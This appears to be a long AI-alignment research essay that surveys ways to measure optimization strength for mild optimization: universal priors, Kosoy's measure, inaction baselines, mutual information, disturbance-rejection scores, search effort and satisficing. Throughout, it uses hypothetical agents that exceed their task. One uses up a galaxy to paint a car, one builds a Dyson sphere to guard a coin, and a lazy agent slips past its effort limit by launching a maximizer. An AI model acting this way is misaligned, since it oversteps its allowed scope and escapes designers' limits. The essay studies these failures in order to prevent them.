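Most tasks have too little symmetry to determine a reference distribution. For example, we can't swap painting a car at home with commandeering the town's paint and leave the rest of the problem unchanged. If a problem has some symmetries, they divide the options into groups whose members can be exchanged, and every option within a group must have the same probability. But symmetry doesn't determine how much probability each group gets. Ten identical cans of paint should be equally likely to be used, but their symmetry doesn't determine how likely the painter is to use any of them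 rather than go to the body shop.

An infinite set of options can be highly symmetric and still lack a suitable distribution. If the options are the integers and adding 1 to each leaves the problem unchanged, then every integer should be equally likely. But the probabilities cannot then sum to 1, because their sum is 0 if each is zero and infinite if each is positive.

Symmetry also conflicts with the goal. If a change counts as a symmetry only when it leaves the goal unchanged, it exchanges each outcome with an equally good one, so good and bad outcomes always belong to different groups. Optimization power depends on how much probability the good outcomes have, and these symmetries don't determine that. The symmetry must therefore come from the mechanics of the problem, with the goal ignored. For the task with ten million bits, we can treat flipping any single bit as a symmetry of the set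 of strings. This makes all strings equally likely and gives the constant string its implausible 9,999,999 bits.

### Short programs and the choice of machine

Intuitively, the constant string is easy because it has a simple description. A universal prior builds this into the reference distribution. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program. If we choose its program by flipping coins, each program of length L bits has probability 2^(−L). The probability of an outcome is the total probability of all programs that print it, so outcomes with short programs are more likely.

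Suppose the shortest program for printing ten million zeros takes 200 bits. The constant string then scores at most 200 bits of optimization power. If the shortest programs for a pleasant song take around 100,000 bits, and there are not too many of them, the song scores far more. This ranking matches intuition and reverses the one under the uniform distribution. The distribution based on program length also doesn't require a list of equally weighted options.

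*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues that a machine learning method with a single universal bias toward simplicity can succeed in all interesting fields, because the interesting problems have structure that a short program can describe. The paper disputes the view that a successful method needs knowledge of its particular field. People often cite as proof of that view the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all methods do equally well on average over all possible problems.

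However, someone still has to choose the machine. Suppose machine A can imitate machine B using a translation program of c bits. Any program for B then runs on A if we put the translation program in front of it, so every set of outcomes is at least 2^(−c) times as probable on A as on B. The set's score on A is therefore at most c bits higher than on B. The same holds in the other direction, usually with a different constant.

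The constant c doesn't depend on the outcome, so for long strings it may hardly matter. If c is 1,000 bits, the song still scores much more than the constant string. But the painter's and coin guard's scores are around 10 bits or less, and an uncertainty of 1,000 bits makes them meaningless. There is also no upper limit on c, since we can always choose a stranger machine.

The problem is worse for measures that average performance. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a general measure of intelligence for arbitrary machines. It adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer can simulate:

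Intelligence(π) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) · V(π, e), over all environments e

V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. Nobody has to select a set of tests, and simpler environments count for more.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows how much the choice of machine can influence the result. For any environment, such as a game of checkers, we can design a machine that runs checkers when its program is the single digit 1, and runs other environments only when the program begins with a long row of zeros. Checkers then has half of all the possible weight, and everything else has almost none. The agent's "universal" intelligence is therefore half its checkers score plus a tiny remainder.

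Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which it scores almost as high as any policy can. They construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. They give this environment 1/ε times the weight of the ordinary universal mixture, where ε is a small number. An agent that deviates can expect a reward of less than ε, so it should follow the policy whenever it expects more than ε from doing so. While it follows the policy, it never sees evidence against the penalty, because the two environments look identical.

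AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a universal prior, has by design the highest possible intelligence on the machine that defines that prior. But if we measure it with another machine, on which its first action almost certainly leads to zero reward forever, it scores almost 0, while a different agent can score almost 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is entirely subjective.

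A small constant is enough to cause this because each additional bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Ten bits reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024, which can determine almost all of a score between 0 and 1. Optimization power is measured in bits, so the same ten bits change it by at most 10. Sequence prediction is similarly robust, since a different machine adds only a limited number of wrong predictions. But an agent may never try the action that would show its prior to be wrong.

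We might require a natural machine, meaning that it and ordinary machines can imitate each other with short programs. This doesn't exclude the prior that favors doing nothing. Leike and Hutter calculate that, with ε at 1/1,000, their machine needs only 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. An ordinary machine imitating theirs needs a description of the favored policy, but "do nothing" is about as short as a policy can be. We also still have to choose an ordinary machine to start from. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice in 2010 by letting machines imitate one another at random, with shorter translations more likely, and looking for a stable distribution over machines, but he found that none exists.

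Giving all environments equal weight could avoid the need for program lengths, but Hibbard proved that it gives every agent exactly the same intelligence when the environments are finite machines that never return to an earlier state. He thinks the physical universe is like this, because some irreversible process is always under way. For each machine that gives a certain reward at some point, there is another that is identical except that it gives a different reward there. The agent reaches that point at most once and behaves the same way beforehand in both machines, so every reward is equally likely whatever the agent does, and the past contains no information about the future.

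Hibbard therefore proposed weighting environments by their length in an ordinary programming language, with limits on length and built-in arithmetic so that the environments resemble the physical world. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it explicitly depends on human judgment about which worlds matter.

Symmetry can fix one point on the intelligence scale. Leike and Hutter mention a "symmetric" universal prior that gives an agent acting at random a score of 1/2. Suppose we pair each environment with a twin that pays 1 − r wherever the original pays r, and give both the same weight. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves identically in the two, so its scores sum to 1 and average 1/2. Doing nothing also scores 1/2, which makes this a natural zero point for strength. But symmetry doesn't determine how much weight each pair should have. The rewards also come from outside. McCane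 (2026) tries to solve this separate problem in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* by looking for a canonical reward.

### Kosoy's measure

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy applies the universal prior to policies instead of environments. Draw a policy π′ at random, with simpler policies more likely, and ask how probable it is that π′ does at least as well as the system's policy π:

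g(π, U) = −log₂ Pr[expected utility of π′ ≥ expected utility of π]

This is Yudkowsky's optimization power with policies as the outcomes. To decide how much a program resembles an agent, Kosoy subtracts K(U), the length of the shortest description of the utility function U. Without this subtraction, even a rock could get credit for optimizing a utility function that rewards doing exactly what the rock does. Describing such a function takes about as many bits as describing the policy, and a random draw produces the policy with a probability of roughly 2 to the minus that length, so the optimization power and K(U) roughly cancel.

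When program length is the only measure of simplicity, changing the machine changes the score by at most a constant. This is also true of optimization power, but not of Legg and Hutter's intelligence. Because of this bound, the rigged machine that gives doing nothing a high score is less of a problem.

A more serious problem for mild optimization is that perfect maximizers can be simple. Given a description of the goal and a model of the world, a few lines of code can try every plan and keep the best. In a finite task such as painting a car, a random draw therefore produces a maximizer with a probability of at least about 2 to the minus the combined length of the goal description, world model and search code. After we subtract K(U), the score cannot exceed the combined length of the world model and search code by much, however long the search runs. A comment on *the learning theoretic agenda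 status 2023*, an overview of this work's research program, raises a similar concern about a measure called ADAM, which is that some very agentic programs might score low because explicit optimization algorithms have short descriptions.

Kosoy has also described a version that penalizes policies for computing time and memory as well as length. An exhaustive search then receives a large penalty, so a random draw is less likely to produce it. However, somebody has to choose how heavily to penalize the use of each resource.

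### Doing nothing

Inaction seems a natural reference because designers want to know what difference the system makes. Before they switch it on, the comparison is fairly clear, since they can ask how likely the car is to become pink if the machine stays off. In the town where a neighbor was going to paint the car anyway, that probability is 0.999, so the machine gets almost no credit.

Once the system is running, "no action" can mean several things. Suppose we ask what would happen if a robot arm did nothing while it was spraying the car. If doing nothing means sending no new commands, the arm may keep spraying until the paint runs out. If it means cutting the power, the arm may fall onto the hood. Returning the arm to a resting position is safer, but it is a deliberate movement. It is also unclear whether planning counts as doing nothing, since it uses energy and may affect what the system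 does later.

The score also depends on when inaction is assumed to begin. Suppose the car would become pink with probability 0.001 if the painter had never been switched on. The painter orders a fleet of machines that will finish the job by themselves with probability 0.999. A pink car scores 9.97 bits if the default is that the painter was never switched on, but 0.001 bits if the default is that the painter stops just after placing the order, because the default then includes the fleet. The lazy agent benefits from the same ambiguity, because once it has started the maximizer, everything the maximizer does would also happen if the agent did nothing.

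We could instead score each step by how much it increases the probability of success. If a step raises the probability from p to p′, it scores log₂(p′/p) bits. Placing the order then scores 9.96 bits and waiting scores 0. The total depends only on the first and last probabilities, so it doesn't change with how we divide the work into steps. But each probability describes what would happen if the system stopped there, so we still need to define stopping. The galaxy plan also scores only about 0.001 bits more than the ordinary plan.

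Even a precise definition of inaction does not give a distribution. It specifies what the system does, but the probabilities also depend on the weather, the neighbors and how long we wait. As with the two identical rooms, someone still has to decide how much these factors vary.

### The system's own average behavior

The last candidate compares what a system does in each situation with what it does on average. Let p(s) be the probability of situation s. The system's average probability of taking action a is

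p(a) = Σ p(s) · π(a|s), over all situations s

The mutual information between situation and action is the average KL divergence between the system's behavior in a situation and this overall average:

I(S; A) = Σ p(s) · π(a|s) · log₂(π(a|s)/p(a)), over all situations s and actions a

Mutual information measures how many bits the situation reveals about the action. If a painter uses the body shop when it is open and paints at home when it is closed, and the shop is open half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit. Economists use the same quantity in theories of rational inattention, where people have limited attention and must use some of it to respond to their circumstances.

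*Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) optimizes the reference distribution together with the policy instead of fixing it in advance. The reference that minimizes the expected KL penalty is the policy's own average across states, and the expected penalty then equals the mutual information between states and actions. The system itself therefore determines the reference, given the states it encounters.

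For any other reference γ, the average KL divergence splits into two parts:

Σ p(s) · KL(π(·|s) ‖ γ) = I(S; A) + KL(p(a) ‖ γ)

The first part comes from the system responding differently to different situations. The second part is the distance between the system's overall behavior and γ, and it is zero when that behavior is used as the reference.

A measure used for mild optimization needs to keep the second part. Suppose a painter follows the same plan, which uses up a galaxy, in every situation, whether the body shop is open or closed. Then π(a|s) and p(a) are both 1 for that plan, and the score is log₂ 1 = 0. If there are 1,024 possible plans, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution is 10 bits, all in the second part. The painter that only checks whether the shop is open scores 1 bit, as does a thermostat that turns on the heating on half of all days, depending on the temperature,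 so both count as stronger optimizers than the painter that uses up a galaxy.

The coin guard also scores zero if it vaporizes every coin and builds a Dyson sphere each time. A program that always prints the same string scores zero whether the string is constant or a song. Mutual information is zero exactly when the action doesn't depend on the situation, and it doesn't measure how extreme the action is.

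Penalizing mutual information can even make a mild system extreme. Suppose a system succeeds with probability 0.9999 if it uses the body shop when the shop is open and paints at home otherwise, and with probability 0.999 if it uses up a galaxy every time. Without a penalty, a maximizer chooses the ordinary plans. A penalty of 0.01 per bit lowers the value of those plans to 0.9899, so using up a galaxy becomes the better choice.

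In tasks with many steps, the average is over the situations the policy itself brings about, so a system can reduce its score by making its surroundings more uniform. For example, a painter that permanently closed the body shop would always face the same situation and would score zero from then on.

We could replace the current average with the system's past behavior, so that a sudden change to extreme plans would score highly. The first time the painter used up a galaxy, the plan would have a past frequency of zero and therefore an infinite score. Once the painter had followed that plan on half of all past days, it would score 1 bit, and with further repetition the score would approach zero. If the system was already extreme when the record began, even the first measurement would not detect it.

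## Measures of regulation and of search effort

The measures so far compare a system's results or choices with alternatives, but we can also look at how the system works. Some systems keep a target steady by correcting whatever disturbs it, as a thermostat does. Others search through many options before they act, as a chess program does. Demski's *Selection vs Control* calls regulation "control" and search "selection". It compares plants to very complex thermostats, because they achieve complicated goals without an explicit target. Guided missiles are mostly similar, since they may track a target with a simple model of the world but probably steer by formula rather than search. A chess program usually finds its moves by searching, but it is also a controller because every move counts in the game it is playing.

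We can state without probabilities how much of a disturbance a system removes and how many resources its search uses. Either quantity might give a distribution-free measure of optimization strength.

### Recovery from disturbances

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way.

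One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by starting with the guess 1 and repeatedly adjusting it to bring its square closer to 2. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. But the basin does not include every guess. With the step size in Flint's code, overwriting the guess with 100 makes the next guess about −3,900, and the program never recovers.

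A team of builders with a blueprint and materials also qualifies, because if someone removes a wall, the team rebuilds it. Billiard balls don't qualify, since moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

Flint's definition also excludes a bottle cap, a case Daniel Filan raised against other definitions. A water molecule that gets outside the bottle has no tendency to return, so the basin and the target set are the same. By a measure of rarity, however, the cap might count as doing a lot of optimization, because it keeps the water in a tiny fraction of the places it could otherwise be.

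Flint treats the optimizer and its surroundings as one system. For example, a tree can grow back after someone cuts it down, but it has no separate part that optimizes the rest. This approach avoids the problem of removing the agent to construct a baseline. It is less convenient for designers, who want a score for the painter alone rather than for the painter, the car and the town together.

The definition contains no probabilities, but "much smaller" requires a way to compare the sizes of sets. Flint relies on one when he says that the universe, which tends toward a nearly uniform gas, is not an optimizing system, or is only an extremely weak one, because almost all possible configurations are already nearly uniform. His argument in effect gives every configuration equal weight, as a uniform distribution does. We could avoid measuring size by requiring only that the target set be part of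 the basin and not all of it, but then the universe would count as an optimizing system without reservation.

Flint measures degrees of optimization by robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance a system withstands and how large they can be. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from any starting point inside it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball there can also lift it over a barrier, so adding the robot makes the system more robust to barriers. But the robot also adds weaknesses, because changing a single bit of its code might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. One system is clearly more robust than another only if it withstands everything the other does. Otherwise, comparing them requires someone to decide how to weigh different kinds of disturbance, such as a barrier and a changed bit.

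*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished online essay, calls the definition "way too lenient" because it counts a ball rolling downhill. Dovetail accepts that the ball counts. Its page *Optimization* treats agents as a special type of optimization process, more dangerous than a ball in a valley because they are "trying" to bring about the change. The disagreement is partly about what the word "optimization" should mean, and another Dovetail page, *Defining optimization*, acknowledges that no formal definition is currently accepted. For mild optimization, the leniency is a practical problem, since a measure that covers rolling balls needs another feature to distinguish the dangerous systems.

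*Robust Constraint* replaces probabilities with a list, for each state of the world, of the states that could come next. A set of constraints holds the world at level p for t steps if even the worst state that could follow after t steps is at least as good as p. For example, a locked garage might keep a car pink for a year. The definition needs no distribution, but the result depends heavily on which states are listed. If the lists always include a meteorite strike, no garage can guarantee that the car stays pink for even one step.

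### How much of a disturbance gets through

A series of online posts on defining optimization turns recovery into a number. An early version compared entropies, but the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the scale that describes it. A later version compares two effects of the same disturbance, one when the system responds and one when it doesn't. If z is the disturbance and x is the target, the score is

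R = −log₂( |dx/dz| with the system responding / |dx/dz| with the system held fixed )

The derivative dx/dz is how far the target moves per unit of disturbance. A system that doesn't respond scores 0, one that makes the disturbance worse scores below 0, and one that cancels it completely scores infinity.

Suppose a cold spell would lower a room's temperature by 10 degrees if the heater stayed at its present setting. For every degree the room cools, a thermostat adds enough heat to offset 99 degrees of cooling. If x is the remaining drop, then x = 10 − 99x, so x = 0.1. The thermostat has reduced the drop from 10 degrees to 0.1 degrees, so it scores −log₂(0.1/10), or 6.64 bits.

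The score doesn't depend on the temperature scale. Changing the scale from x to f(x) multiplies both derivatives by f′(x), because both are taken at the same undisturbed temperature, and the factor cancels. A new scale for the disturbance cancels in the same way. This is an advantage over optimization power, which changed with the scale that the observer treated as uniform. The cancellation is exact only for very small disturbances or for scales that differ by a constant factor and a shift, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we squared the temperatures of a room that starts at 20 degrees, the same 10-degree disturbance would give 6.23 bits.

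The measure can also fail when the target has more than one dimension, because the score can depend on the choice of units. Suppose the cold spell also changes the humidity by 10 percentage points, which the thermostat does not affect. If we combine the two changes by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the thermostat reduces the total from 14.14 to 10.0005, for a score of 0.5 bits. If we measure temperature in thousandths of a degree instead, the total falls from about 10,000 to about 100, for a score of 6.64 bits. Comparing the volumes over which small disturbances spread the target would remove the dependence on units, but a system that reduces temperature disturbances a hundredfold and magnifies humidity disturbances a hundredfold would then score 0.

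The formula replaces the reference distribution with a counterfactual in which the same system is held fixed. This is easier to specify than "doing nothing" was for the robot arm. In the thermostat example, a 10-degree disturbance would lower the temperature by 10 degrees whether the heater was off or held at any constant level. But we still have to decide what counts as part of the system. Suppose it became 20 degrees colder outside and the walls kept out half of the change. With only the heater held fixed, the score is 6.64 bits. The score rises to 7.64 bits if we count the walls as part of the system and compare with a room that lacks them.

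The score also depends on the choice of disturbances. The thermostat scores 6.64 bits against cold weather and 0 against a power cut. Averaging over disturbances would require weights, which would bring back a probability distribution. Taking the lowest score would give almost every system 0, because some disturbance can disable it.

In the car example, the measure distinguishes the mild painter from one that guards its work. Suppose a vandal sprays a square meter of the car blue. The mild painter has left, so the patch stays and the painter scores 0. A guard that repaints 99% of the patch scores 6.64 bits. The thermostat gets the same score as the guard, and a laboratory thermostat that cuts a 10-degree disturbance to 0.001 degrees scores 13.3. A harmless device can score higher than a dangerous one because the score measures how precisely a system corrects disturbances, but not what it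 will do to correct them or how much of the world it affects.

Conversely, a dangerous system can score 0 if it follows a fixed plan. For example, a painter that uses up a galaxy without checking whether anything has gone wrong scores 0 because it doesn't respond to disturbances. The lazy agent also scores 0 once it has started the maximizer, unless we count the maximizer as part of the agent. The agent at the two buttons gets the same score whichever it presses. This fits the intuition that both presses are easy, but the scores match only because the agent does no regulating.

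The measure also gives a system the same score whether it holds a room at a comfortable temperature or a deadly one. Using utility as the target doesn't fix this, because U and −U change by equal amounts and differ only in sign. It also leaves the score undefined if utility has a smooth peak at the temperature the thermostat maintains. At that peak, a tiny change in temperature has no first-order effect on utility whether or not the thermostat responds, so both derivatives are 0.

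### Power and effort

Regulation is a system's response to a disturbance. A system can also optimize by searching before it acts, and the natural quantity to measure in that case is effort, meaning the resources the search uses.

Two searches can achieve the same optimization power with different amounts of effort. Suppose a list contains 1,048,576 names in alphabetical order. A program that reads from the top needs about 524,000 comparisons on average to find a name. A program that repeatedly checks the middle name and discards the half that cannot contain the target needs about 20. Both find the same entry, one in 2²⁰, so both results have an optimization power of 20 bits under a uniform distribution, but the first program makes about 26,000 times as many comparisons. Yampolskiy (2011) makes a similar point about brute force, which tries every possibility. It is the simplest algorithm to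 discover and understand, and it gives exact answers to problems for which faster methods often give only approximate ones. However, people usually consider it too inefficient to be useful for difficult problems of realistic size.

We could measure effort in trials, computing steps, time or energy, but these measures can give different results. A thousand processors may finish a search in a thousandth of the time while performing the same number of steps. A more efficient chip performs those steps with less energy, and a program with more memory may need fewer steps. *Robust Constraint* objects that relating optimization power to resources assumes the resources can be added up on a single scale. The objection also applies to a limit on effort. If we limit only one resource, the system can use more of another, and if we limit a weighted total, we have to choose the weights.

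Dovetail gives "optimization power" another meaning, the amount of optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. In this sense, finding the name in a second takes more power than finding it in an hour, even if both searches make the same number of comparisons.

### The difficulty of a problem

The number of trials is a poor measure of search effort when a little knowledge can replace many of them. In *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter consider finding where 3x² + x is largest between −1 and 1, to within 0.001. Trying one point in each interval of length 0.001 takes about 2,000 trials. Someone who knows calculus needs to compare only three points: the two ends and −1/6, where the slope is zero. The largest value is 4, at x = 1.

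They define the difficulty of a problem as

D = min [ ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) ], over all programs p that solve the problem

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. A program solves the problem only if it also outputs a proof that its answer is correct. Without this condition, every problem with a short answer would be easy, because a program could simply print "1" without doing any work.

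The formula adds the program's length to the logarithm of its running time because knowledge can replace search. A program can find one option among N by trying them all, which takes about N steps and adds log₂ N bits to the total. It can instead contain the answer, which typically takes about log₂ N bits of code, so the total is about the same in both cases.

Exhaustive search also shows that the difficulty is at most about log₂ N bits, plus a constant and an allowance for listing the N options. If only one option is best, log₂ N is its optimization power under a uniform distribution. The rarity of the best option is therefore roughly an upper limit on the difficulty of finding it, and the problem may be much easier if it has structure that a program can use.

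The two string tasks show how large the gap can be. Suppose, as before, that a 200-bit program can print the constant string. It takes a little over ten million steps, so the running time adds only about 23 bits. Even with a short proof included, the difficulty is a few hundred bits, far below the string's optimization power of almost ten million bits. The song is much more difficult, as it was under a universal prior, provided that someone can write a test for pleasant music.

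The definition still depends on a reference machine. Alpcan and colleagues consider the choice of machine inessential, but, as with universal priors, it can change the score of a small task, such as painting a car, by more than the score itself.

A more important limitation for mild optimization is that D describes the problem, not the system. It is the lowest total that any program could achieve, however much work the system does. One painter might find a suitable primer after ten trials, while another compares a billion primers before choosing the same one. Both have solved the same problem, so D is the same for both. To tell them apart, we have to measure each one's effort.

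### When search has a price

All real systems have limited computing power, and Arbital's *Other-izing* points out that no such agent can calculate the expected utility of every possible action. It asks for a decision rule that suits these agents, ideally one with adjustable strength. A penalty on search would provide that adjustment, because a system penalized for each option it examines has a reason to stop searching.

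Suppose a painter receives offers of paint one at a time. Their utilities are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and each new offer costs 0.02. Let r be the utility at which the painter is indifferent between accepting an offer and asking for another. The next offer beats r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, it is better by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from another offer is therefore (1 − r)²/2. Setting this equal to the cost gives

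(1 − r)²/2 = 0.02, so r = 0.8

The painter accepts the first offer of at least 0.8. One offer in five is that good, so the painter sees five offers on average. The accepted offer has an average utility of 0.9, and searching uses up an average of 0.1, which leaves 0.8. Accepting the first option above a set level resembles what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, but here the level is determined by how much utility the painter loses with each offer it sees.

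The stopping level also depends on the distribution of offers, as the table shows. In the fourth row, good offers are less common, and the probability that an offer exceeds x is (1 − x)². In the last row, offers start at 1 and have no upper limit, and the probability that an offer exceeds x is 1/x².

| Offers | Cost of each offer | Stopping level | Average number of offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 |
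| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 0.02 | 9.37 | 15.8 |
| 0 to 1, with fewer good offers | 0.02 | 0.61 | 6.5 |
| 1 and above, with rare extreme offers | 0.02 | 50 | 2,500 |

Nobody has to choose this distribution from outside if it describes the offers the painter will actually receive. We can also count offers without knowing it. But designers who set the price at 0.02 need to know the distribution to tell whether the painter will examine five offers or 2,500. The last row is especially worrying because, if the rare, extremely high scores come mostly from errors in the utility function, the price allows the longest search where Goodhart's law makes search most dangerous.

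The price is also not invariant under positive affine transformations of utility. Multiplying every utility by 10 while keeping the cost at 0.02 raises the average number of offers from 5 to 15.8. The parameter β in the KL penalty has the same weakness.

The painter is still a maximizer of utility minus the cost of search, so it has a reason to reduce that cost. If a faster computer cut the cost of examining each offer from 0.02 to 0.0002, the painter's expected net utility would rise from 0.8 to 0.98. It would therefore pay up to 0.18 for the computer, and then examine ten times as many offers.

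### Effort in the test cases

Measuring effort immediately reveals the coin guard, even though its goal is easy. Vaporizing a coin takes tens of kilojoules. A star like the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ joules per second, so a complete Dyson sphere collects about 10²² times as much energy in one second as the guard needed to destroy the coin. The sphere barely affected the measures based on rarity.

Unlike the rarity and utility measures, energy use also distinguishes the car painter's galaxy plan from a better primer with the same probability of success. According to Arbital, a system would use up all the energy in the universe if, for every plan, it preferred another that took one more erg, a very small unit of energy. An energy limit would prevent this directly, whatever the utility function.

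These results require us to count the energy the system uses to carry out its plan. If we count only the computation used to choose a plan, the galaxy plan scores low when it is the first one the system considers. But if we include the energy used to carry it out, we no longer measure only optimization, since an aluminum smelter may use as much electricity as a city while following a fixed routine. A limit on total energy is closer to a limit on impact, and it might also rule out useful work that takes a lot of energy but little search.

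Measuring effort gives intuitive results in the button and string examples, since pressing either button takes the same small effort and composing a song takes far more effort than printing zeros.

The lazy agent is the clearest failure, because a limit on its own effort makes starting a maximizer more attractive. In principle, counting the effort of any optimizers the agent creates would solve the problem.

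### Search done in advance

A system can also use little search effort because most of the search took place before anyone started using it. Beren Millidge analyzes this possibility in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer, such as a chess program that examines possible moves and replies, searches for a good answer each time it faces a new situation. An amortized optimizer instead learns from many examples how to go straight from a situation to an answer. Training takes a lot of computation, but it is spread over many uses, so the total computation per answer becomes small.

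With enough computing power, a direct chess program needs only the rules of the game to play extremely well. An amortized one must first be trained on millions of games, but can then choose a move without searching. Many systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, uses what it learned in training to guide its search and to evaluate positions without playing them out.

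One reader of Millidge's essay illustrated the difference with language models. Suppose developers have a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They could generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, or they could use the reward model to train the language model to give a high-scoring answer on its first attempt. Both methods optimize for the same reward, but if the first generates 1,024 answers, it takes over a thousand times as much effort per question as the second. A limit on effort during use would therefore restrict the first method but barely affect the second. The reader noted that the methods are not fully interchangeable, because research has found that performance changes differently under each as optimization against the reward model increases.

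We could include the effort of training, but then we have to decide how to share it among the answers. If training takes a trillion steps, each answer accounts for 100 billion steps after ten questions but only one step after a trillion questions, even though the system hasn't changed. Counting all the training effort toward every answer would avoid this, but we would still need to decide how far back to count. A pocket calculator depends on centuries of work in mathematics, and human brains depend on a vast amount of evolutionary trial and error.

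Another possible solution is to apply the formula from Alpcan and colleagues to the program that the system actually runs, rather than to the best possible program. A search through a million options then adds about 20 bits for running time. If training stores the result instead, it adds about 20 bits of program length, so the score stays about the same. But a program's length includes everything it has learned, whether or not the task needs it, so a language model with billions of parameters could score billions of bits for adding two and two.

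Low search effort during use might still be a sign of safety. Millidge argues that a direct optimizer with more computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its previous behavior, whereas an amortized optimizer mostly gets better at reproducing the distribution of solutions in its training data. If that distribution contains very few dangerous solutions, more computation should make the amortized optimizer safer, and the main risk is that it generalizes wrongly from its training data.

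Some readers doubted that the two types are so easy to separate. A trained network might learn to search internally. Millidge considers this possible, but thinks powerful search would be difficult in networks that process each input in a fixed number of steps. A language model can partly get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, because each word it writes becomes input for the next step. Millidge describes such reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimization. A count of computing steps would rise with longer reasoning, but it would not show whether training had fitted a search into the fixed steps.

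Another reader pointed out that the training data may contain extreme solutions, particularly if a system generates the data by exploring. An amortized optimizer would then learn to reproduce them with little effort, and removing them from the data could be as difficult as preventing a direct optimizer from finding them. Millidge's safety argument therefore requires whoever assembles the training data to supply a distribution of harmless solutions, just as the designers of a quantilizer have to supply γ.

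## Satisficing and aspiration levels

The main attempt to limit a system without using a reference distribution is to give it a target. The designer decides what result would be good enough, and the system accepts any result at least that good.

Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" into economics in 1956, according to *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (Dumas and Heitzig, 2023). His satisficing agent searches through the alternatives until it finds one that returns more than a set level, called its aspiration.

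Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, also treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop searching. In a cafeteria, a satisficer walks along the line and takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough. An optimizer continues to the end, or until she runs out of time, and takes the best one. A subtler optimizer stops when looking further isn't worth it, like the painter who paid for each offer of paint. She may end up with the same meal as the satisficer, but unlike the satisficer, she needs to know how likely a better meal is.

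Schmidtz distinguishes satisficing, which is a way of pursuing an end, from having moderate preferences, which is about how much a person wants. Someone who will settle for nothing less than being a millionaire by thirty can be a satisficer with immoderate preferences, and an optimizer who needs little to be fully satisfied has moderate ones.

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a project on AI systems that aim for a target instead of a maximum. A reader of Heitzig's *My lab's small AI safety agenda* objected that a world made of 10% paperclips and 90% other things nobody cares about is no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Heitzig replied that people might survive an agent that stops at 10%. Both comments concern the size of the target, which satisficing doesn't specify.

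Schmidtz's defense of satisficing also relies on circumstances that a machine may not share. He finds it hard to see why someone who already has a clear ranking of the options would choose a worse one. Satisficing makes sense for people because they have to search, and they can't spend the time they use looking for a house on their other goals. A powerful planner with a single task may have no other goals and may search with little effort. In that case, its reason to stop must come from its designers' distrust of the utility function. People also adjust their aspiration levels as they search. A buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may decide that he set his level too low and keep looking. If a system could revise its own target like this, the target would not limit it.

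### Three definitions of "good enough"

Designers can build the target into the utility function, as in the car painter's 0-or-1 utility, but the painter can still gain by making success slightly more probable. A cap has the same weakness. If utility counts pink cars only up to 100, a system that has painted 100 can still gain by painting more in case it has miscounted. One reader of Heitzig's agenda considered an AI with the goal of making a billion paperclips. The AI might decide that its best odds come from improving the paperclip business or from eliminating humanity, and the limit of a billion doesn't exclude either.

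Designers can instead set a threshold t on expected utility and let the system carry out any policy π with

E_π[U] ≥ t

If t is 0.95, the painter can apply one ordinary coat of paint, which succeeds with probability 0.999, and stop. But it can also choose a plan that succeeds with probability 0.99999999. The threshold permits mild plans without excluding extreme ones. Arbital notes that at many steps in a system's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random good one. Building a maximizer may also meet the threshold, a problem the next section discusses.

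Stuart Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer adds an upper limit. It has two bounds, L and H, and accepts a policy only if

L ≤ E_π[U] ≤ H

In general, it won't turn itself into a maximizer of U, because that could take expected utility above H, or into a minimizer, because that could take it below L.

In one of Armstrong's examples, a random process draws two numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent sees both and chooses one, which becomes its utility. Choosing at random gives an expected utility of 1/2, and always taking the larger number gives 2/3. If the window is a narrow band around 1/2, the agent can choose at random. If the band is around 2/3, it has to act almost exactly like a maximizer. For a band around 25/48, one acceptable policy is to take the larger number when both are above 1/2 and choose at random otherwise:

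1/4 · 5/6 + 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 25/48

The three terms cover the cases where both numbers, only one, or neither is above 1/2. (Armstrong gives 19/48, because he uses 1/3 instead of 5/6 in the first term.) He observes that this policy doesn't maximize any natural utility function. A window can therefore produce behavior that is not equivalent to maximization, depending on where the window lies in the achievable range.

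The bounds have to apply to expected utility, not to the utility that results. If designers gave the system 1 point for a result between L and H and 0 for any other, and it maximized its expected points, it would again try to raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Heitzig makes a similar point in reply to critics who assume that a satisficer maximizes the probability of meeting its constraint. His designs specify a probability of success well below 100%, so that meeting the target doesn't become an optimization problem again.

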